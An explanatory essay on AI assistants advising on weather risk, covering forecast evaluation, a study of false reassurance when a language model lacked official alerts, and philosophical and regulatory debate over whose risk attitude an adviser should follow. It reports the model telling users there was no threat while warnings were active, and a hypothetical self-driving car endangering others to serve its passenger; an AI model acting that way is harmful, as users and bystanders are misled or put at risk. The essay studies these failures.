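The results for actual costs are more convincing than those for the cost gap. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap separately for each forecast before averaging, which can reward overconfidence. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 5% and the host goes without a tent. A forecast of 5% leads the host to expect a cost of $100, but the actual cost is either nothing or $2,000, so the gap averages $190. A wrong forecast of 0% would have an average gap of only $100. The AI model's temperature forecasts tended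 to be overconfident, so this could explain part of its advantage.

The actual costs cover only 2021, and the researchers judged each system against a different record of the weather. They also invented the cost functions, because they could find none that real decision makers had written down. Still, the results are a good reason to test a weather source on the kind of decision the user faces before relying on it.

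A forecast can also leave out the quantity its user needs. A gardener cares about the lowest temperature of the night, but many AI models predict temperatures only at fixed times. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lowest temperature at those times can never be below the true minimum and is often above it. If a model predicts 2°C at midnight and 1°C at 6 a.m., the temperature may still fall below freezing in between. An assistant that used only those two predictions would underestimate the chance of frost. Rauba and colleagues, whose company, Salient, sells forecasts, trained their model to predict daily minimums and maximums directly.

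### Alerts the assistant couldn't see

A more serious gap is a lack of access to official warnings. The developer of Stormwise, an open-source assistant for severe weather preparation, was testing it during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. A version without access to alerts reported that there were none, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) recorded real alerts over five days in October 2026 and replayed them to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure how often it gave false reassurance. The test included 69 cases with an active alert and 32 quiet ones. Fadurudeen counted a response as false reassurance if it described conditions as calm, or said there was no immediate threat, while an alert was active.

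| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or greater alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and Stormwise's usual instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 38% | 97% | 47% |
| No alerts, told to admit this | 45% | 100% | 47% |

Without alerts, the model gave false reassurance in 26 of the 69 cases. In another 26, it played down the danger or discussed a different danger. None of its responses flatly denied that an alert existed, as the Tucson response had, but a user could still have concluded there was nothing to worry about.

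Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see alerts did not solve the problem. The model admitted this in only 12 of the 69 cases and gave false reassurance in 31, up from 26 without the instruction. That increase could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement. An earlier trial of the instruction had found no false reassurance, but with only 16 cases it was too small to be reliable.

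Giving the model the alerts eliminated false reassurance, but with neutral instructions it still raised some alarm, nearly always minor, on 88% of quiet days. Adding a sentence that told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced this to 31%. Removing the same sentence from Stormwise's usual instructions made almost no difference, so other parts of those instructions must also have helped.

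Live data can cause problems of its own. Fadurudeen found that an early version of the test set included ten tsunami warnings that were only tests of the warning system. Stormwise didn't filter these out, so it could have presented them to users as real. It also failed to return advice in three of the alert cases, probably because the answers exceeded its output limit.

Fadurudeen built Stormwise and was the only person to label the responses, using categories written after a first round of labelling. The new categories lowered the rate of false reassurance for the usual version of Stormwise from 9% to zero. Even 9% would be far below 38%, so the benefit of alerts is probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain. The logging computer was asleep 77% of the time and probably missed many short warnings. None of the alerts was in the most severe category, and the results may not apply to tornadoes,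 hurricanes or other models.

### Why a better threshold would not have helped

Suppose storm warnings are in force on one day in 20 in the host's town. The chance of a storm is 60% on those days and 2% on the others, so it averages about 5%. An assistant with no access to warnings or other information about the day's weather might forecast a 5% chance every day. Its forecasts would be well calibrated, but it would never advise the host to hire a tent.

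On warning days, going without a tent costs the host $1,200 on average, while hiring one costs $300. Learning that the host's threshold is 15% rather than 30% or 50% makes no difference, because 5% is below all three. A threshold under 5% would protect the host on warning days, but only by recommending a $300 tent for every party.

| Policy | Host's average cost per party |
|---|---|
| No warnings, any threshold above 5% | $98 |
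| No warnings, any threshold below 5% | $300 |
| Warnings, any threshold between 2% and 60% | $53 |

Access to warnings saves the host $45 per party, and with that access even a rough threshold is good enough. In Sun and colleagues' breakdown of regret, the $900 lost on each warning day is all belief loss. Asking more about the host's preferences or calculating costs perfectly would not reduce it.

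An assistant that has the warnings still needs a probability to compare with the threshold. Stormwise passes the model an alert's name, severity, urgency, area and headline, but not the event's probability. Records of how often similar warnings came true could provide an estimate. The absence of a warning doesn't mean the chance is zero. A forecaster may issue warnings only above 60%, while the host wants a tent at 15%, so the assistant should also check the ordinary forecast.

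Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish finding no alert from not having checked. Instructing the assistant to admit that it hadn't checked didn't work reliably, so ordinary code could enforce the distinction. If the request for alerts failed, the code would stop the assistant from telling the host to go without a tent and would show a link to the official warnings instead.

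## Arguments: whose risk attitude should the advice follow?

Suppose a calibrated forecast gives a 10% chance of a storm. Under the average-expense rule, the host, whose cost-loss ratio is 15%, should not hire a tent, but this host wants one whenever the chance is 8% or more. Better forecasts can't settle whether the assistant should follow the rule or the host, because that depends on what an adviser owes the person asking.

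The case for following the host has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable people can differ in their attitude to risk, even if they agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome is.
2. An adviser should serve the person's own ends.
3. The advice should therefore use that person's attitude to risk.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the deferential view and compares it with two others. On the permissive view, someone choosing for another person may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the required view, they must use one particular attitude, such as caring only about the average, whatever the other person prefers.

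### Can reasonable people differ about risk?

In Thoma's main example, a patient chooses between a treatment that is certain to shorten their life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second shortens life by 1.8 years on average, so it is better for a patient who cares only about the average. A patient who values every year equally might still choose the first to avoid any chance of losing 18 years. Thoma thinks both choices seem reasonable.

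Strict defenders of expected utility theory disagree. They think a rational person maximises average utility, so if every year is equally valuable to the patient, only the second treatment is rational. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of argument for the theory. The first is that it follows from axioms, basic conditions that rational choices supposedly satisfy. The second is that maximising average utility gives better results in the long run.

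Buchak rejects one of the axioms, and a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows why someone might. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

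In both cases, the bolder option swaps an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and leaves everything else the same. Expected utility theory therefore implies that anyone who prefers it in one case should prefer it in the other. Buchak's theory allows the popular answers, because only the first swap gives up a certainty. With the weighting r(x) = x², someone who considers $5 million twice as good as $1 million would give both popular answers. That doesn't prove the answers are rational, since a defender of the axioms can say that most people make a mistake here.

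The long-run argument is weak for someone who faces a choice only once. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one flip but accept 100, which reduces the chance of losing money overall from 50% to about 7%. The developer of an assistant that advises a million hosts can also expect their losses to average out, but each host may have only one party.

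Defenders of expected utility can also reply that caution belongs in the utilities. One way is to count worry as part of the outcome. At an 8% chance of a storm, going without a tent costs the host $160 on average, so a host who is indifferent between going without and paying $300 may be willing to pay $140 to avoid an evening of worrying about the weather. Caution is then part of how the host values outcomes, and few people think an adviser should ignore how someone values outcomes. Another way is to let the utility curve reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as the value of each outcome. This accepts the first premise, but Thoma notes that it can't account for the popular answers to Allais's choices.

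Only the strict version of expected utility theory therefore conflicts with the premise, and following the host's risk attitude does little harm even if that version is correct. For the host with $3,000 and logarithmic utility, Buchak's kind of caution lowers the threshold from 9.6% to 4.9%. If forecasts are evenly spread, using the lower threshold by mistake is equivalent to losing less than $4 per forecast.

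### Is a risk attitude one of a person's ends?

In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) gives two reasons why doctors should follow their patients' attitudes to risk. The first is autonomy. A doctor who must choose for a patient can respect the patient by approximating the choice the patient would make, which depends partly on the patient's attitude to risk. The second is the duty to promote the patient's well-being. People's preferences are usually good evidence of what is good for them, and those preferences cover risks as well as outcomes.

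Thoma thinks the strength of these arguments depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose a doctor chooses the gamble for a cautious patient, who then loses no years of life. If the patient values safety for its own sake, the doctor has still deprived them of something they value. But Buchak regards a risk attitude as a way of pursuing one's ends, and on that view the patient got everything they wanted. Thoma compares such an attitude to a shopper's habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping on their behalf has no reason to copy.

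The comparison doesn't fit the tent well, because the two lettuces are equally good, whereas a host without a tent risks a $2,000 loss that they would have paid to avoid. Thoma also argues, more persuasively, that a cautious person may want, or at least tolerate, someone bolder acting for them. Makins similarly describes a patient who always plays safe but wishes they didn't, and concludes that doctors should follow the attitude a patient endorses on reflection.

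This matters for an assistant that learns from past choices, because a record of hiring tents at 8% may reflect a habit the host dislikes. The assistant could describe the pattern and ask whether to keep following it. An assistant that only gives advice also leaves the host more control than a doctor who makes the decision leaves a patient, because the host can reject the advice. But the host can do this sensibly only if the assistant explains the risk attitude it used.

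### Mistakes, unfamiliar dangers and other people

Even if both premises are true, following someone's attitude to risk can require rejecting the threshold they ask for. For example, a host who distrusts forecasters may ask for a tent only when the forecast chance of a storm reaches 30%, believing that the real chance is then 15%. If the forecast is calibrated, the threshold that fits the host's attitude to risk is 15%. The assistant should explain that storms come on about 30 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast, and then ask again. If the host understands this and still wants 30%, the assistant has no mistake to correct.

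People may also choose boldly because they don't know what the danger is like. The inexperienced camper who would stay until the chance of dangerous wind reached 70% in effect treats leaving as a cost of 7 and staying through the wind as a loss of 10. If a night in such wind would really be a loss of 35, the same attitude to risk gives a threshold of 20%. The assistant should describe the broken poles and flying branches before accepting the 70% threshold. But a description can't fully replace experience, so the assistant has more reason to favour caution when the harm would be severe and permanent.

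The argument has a different limit when a risk falls on others. Suppose a band leaves $4,000 of equipment in the neighbour's garden and would have to bear any damage to it. With the neighbour's own possible loss of $1,000, the total at risk is $5,000, so the chance of a storm at which the $300 tent is worth its price falls from 30% to 6%. At a 20% chance of a storm, going without the tent saves the neighbour $100 on average but costs the band an average of $800. Under the second premise, the neighbour's ends determine how to weigh the neighbour's own losses, but not the band's. The assistant should therefore recommend the tent, or at least telling the band, which might gladly pay for it.

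Following a user's caution about one outcome can endanger other people too. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger is very anxious about being late. The car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit to give the passenger the best chance of arriving on time, recklessly endangering everyone else on the road.

When a decision affects several people, following everyone's attitude to risk can also leave the group with less. Suppose two people with Buchak's r(x) = x² can each have $40, or flip a coin to decide which of them gets $100 while the other gets nothing. Each values the flip at $25, so both prefer the $40. But the flip always gives the pair $100 in total, while the other option gives them $80. The $40 option is more equal, which may be a good enough reason to choose it. Thoma describes several proofs that respecting everyone's risk attitude can conflict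 with choosing the option certain to be better overall. One proposal for public risks is to use the population's average attitude, which would still be wrong for many individuals.

### A proxy or a tool?

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two ways of designing an AI agent. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, like a personal assistant who arranges meetings in someone's name. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits, and users choose among tools whose results they can compare. Clatterbuck and colleagues model this on American workplace pension plans, where employees choose from a menu of funds that experts put together.

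They suggest that developers publish track records, such as how many flights users of each version of a travel assistant miss and how long they wait in airports. If forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread between 0 and 100%, the record of tent-booking tools with three fixed thresholds might look like this for hosts who would lose $2,000:

| Tool's threshold | Unused tents per 1,000 parties | Storms without a tent per 1,000 parties | Average cost per party |
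|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 451 | 1 | $287.50 |
| 15% | 361 | 11 | $277.50 |
| 30% | 245 | 45 | $300.00 |

A host can see from the table that the most cautious tool costs $10 more per party than the cheapest and prevents most of the remaining losses. Choosing among the tools this way may be easier than naming a threshold. The developer can also test all three tools before release, whereas a proxy that adapts to each user has no shared track record.

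Clatterbuck and colleagues consider deference most plausible for proxies and leave open what is right for tools. They argue partly from responsibility, since a user may reasonably refuse to regard an action as their own if the agent took a much bolder risk than they would have. This applies strongly to an agent that signs a rental contract in the host's name, and less to an assistant that only answers a question. But a tool doesn't need a fixed attitude to risk. The host can give a calculator a threshold of 8% without expecting it to represent them in any other way.

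Other designs fall between the two. For example, an agent could follow its user's attitude within limits the developer sets, or start with a default and adapt partly to the user.

### What developers owe their users

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for what their agents do, and so have a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. They distinguish negligence, like that of a driver who never has their brakes checked, from recklessness, like that of one who knowingly drives with bad brakes. To avoid negligence, developers should test an agent with different attitudes to risk before releasing it, and tell users the results. To avoid recklessness, they may have to refuse some requests. An investment agent that put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets would be hard to defend, even if the client had chosen the most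 risk-tolerant setting.

What counts as harm depends on the earlier dispute about ends. If people value safety for its own sake, an agent harms them by taking a risk they would have rejected, even if nothing goes wrong. If a risk attitude is only a way of pursuing other ends, the harm is the loss itself or an unreasonable chance of one. The first view gives developers a reason to match each user's risk attitude closely, while the second gives them more freedom to set it themselves.

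Developers can't meet this duty just by getting the user to click "approve". Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, yet prosecutors charged only the driver. Similarly, if an agent asked a host to approve going without a tent just before the rental shop closed, it would shift the blame to the host without giving them a real choice.

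### Should the default be cautious?

Developers still need a default for users whose risk attitude they don't know. Buchak proposes acting on the most cautious reasonable attitude unless the person is known to have a different one. In her example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all of them would rather have taken the risk.

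The example is persuasive partly because a short delay is trivial compared with a serious injury, so people with almost any attitude to risk would favour fixing the belts. It doesn't show that a cautious default is right when caution has serious drawbacks. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle includes the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. Giving losses more weight already assumes a cautious attitude, which is what the principle was meant to justify.

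Buchak has since offered another justification, which is that choosing for someone under risk is like distributing benefits among their possible future selves, and the worst-off self deserves priority. Thoma replies that this reasoning would apply equally when the person's risk attitude is known, yet in that case Buchak would follow the person's own attitude. Thoma also describes Hecht's argument that a gamble can be right for someone if it is their only chance of a minimally decent life.

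How people choose for others doesn't settle the question either. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a meta-analysis of 18 studies by Pavel Atanasov. When losses were possible, people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves by about a third of a standard deviation, but they did not when only gains were at stake. A 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma cites, found no consistent shift towards caution. Even if people were consistently more cautious for others, they could be acting from fear of blame rather than because caution benefits the person receiving the advice.

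Excess caution can cost people a lot of money when they would rather take the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the investment firm Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A portfolio with 30% in stocks would have grown to about $390,000, with a largest fall of 14%. One with 80% in stocks would have grown to about $892,000, with a largest fall of 44%. An investor who could have tolerated the larger fall but held the 30% portfolio would have given up about $500,000 for protection they didn't want. Some investors are cautious about both yearly losses and their retirement income, and these two kinds of caution can require opposite portfolios. An adviser can't follow both, so it should explain the conflict and let the client decide.

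In the tent example, a default threshold of 5% would cost the neighbour about $31 per forecast, if forecasts are evenly spread. If an assistant must use one threshold for both the host and the neighbour, the best is 20%, which costs the two a combined $7.50 per forecast. That threshold is above the host's 15% but below the midpoint of the two users' thresholds, 22.5%, because the host has more to lose. Differences in stakes therefore justify some caution, but not a default that suits only the most cautious user.

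When the assistant doesn't know whether a loss would ruin the user, a better reason for caution is that overestimating what the user can afford to lose does more harm than underestimating it. Using a 15% threshold for the host with only $2,100 is as bad as losing about $32 per forecast. Using that host's 5.1% threshold for a rich host, whose own threshold is 15%, costs about $10 per forecast. A cautious default is therefore reasonable until the assistant learns whether the host could cover a $2,000 bill, which may take only one question.

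### When the attitude is unknown

When the chance of a storm is 60%, almost every host with these costs should get the same advice, and the same is true at 1%, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about their attitude to risk in either case.

At 10%, the assistant can show how the answer depends on the threshold. It could say that going without a tent saves $100 on average but leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing $2,000, so the host should hire one if that loss would be hard to bear. This advice is brief and doesn't require the host to name a threshold. It works less well for someone who wants a plain answer, or for an agent that must act while the user is asleep. Such an agent needs either a risk attitude agreed in advance or a default that the user can see and change.

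Zhou (2026), in a Princeton thesis on regulating AI used in therapy, argues that decision-makers should defer to people's attitudes to risk when they know them. When they don't, Zhou thinks the right approach depends on how many people a decision affects and how often it arises, with more freedom for infrequent decisions. A default in a popular assistant affects many people many times a day, so its developer has more reason to justify it than someone advising a friend about a single party.

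The assistant can also check its default afterwards. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an agent could tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether to keep making similar decisions. The timing could bias the answers, because a host standing in a flooded garden may ask for more caution than they would want a month later. The assistant would get a fairer picture by also asking on some of the occasions when a tent went unused.

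### Willingness and capacity in financial advice

Human financial advisers already have to find out a client's attitude to risk before recommending anything. In the EU, Article 25 of MiFID II, the main directive on investment services, requires investment firms to ask about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. Their recommendations must then fit the client's "risk tolerance and ability to bear losses". The handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, also lists these two separately.

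Risk tolerance is how much risk a client is willing to take. Firms must also consider capacity for loss. Oxford Risk's *Risk Capacity and Capacity for Loss* quotes the FCA's explanation of this as the client's ability to absorb falls in the value of an investment. Firms should take into account whether a loss would seriously damage the client's standard of living. Tolerance and capacity can differ widely. A retired person with no income beyond their investments may enjoy taking risks but be unable to afford the losses, while a millionaire may hate losses that would hardly affect their life.

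A recommendation must fit both the client's willingness to take risk and their ability to bear losses, so the rules override a client's risk attitude only when it is too bold. The firm can't recommend a risky product to the retired person just because they are willing, but the rules don't force the millionaire to take more risk. This approach is easiest to defend when a loss would stop people from pursuing their other goals, and it doesn't help clients whose excessive caution costs them money.

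In December 2025, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, agreed on a reform that also listed ability to bear losses and risk tolerance separately, according to the Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. Parliament unexpectedly rejected the reform on November 12, 2026, by 300 votes to 286, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. Critics said it would add bureaucracy without protecting investors better.

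An assistant could make the same distinction for the tent. A host with $2,100 might say that they are happy to go without a tent when the chance of a storm is below 15%. At a 10% chance, they are willing to take the risk, but a storm would leave them with $100. The assistant should point this out and recommend the tent. MiFID II doesn't give a formula for combining willingness with capacity, so developers would have to choose one and explain it.

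The directive also requires advisers to give ordinary clients a written statement of how the advice fits their preferences and circumstances. For the tent, this could be one line giving the forecast, the threshold and the reason for that threshold. The duty to check suitability applies to advice, but not to every order a client places. If a client initiates an order for a simple product, the firm may carry it out without assessing it, as long as it warns the client that it hasn't done so. Similarly, if the host with $2,100 hears the recommendation and still doesn't want a tent, the assistant can leave it unbooked.
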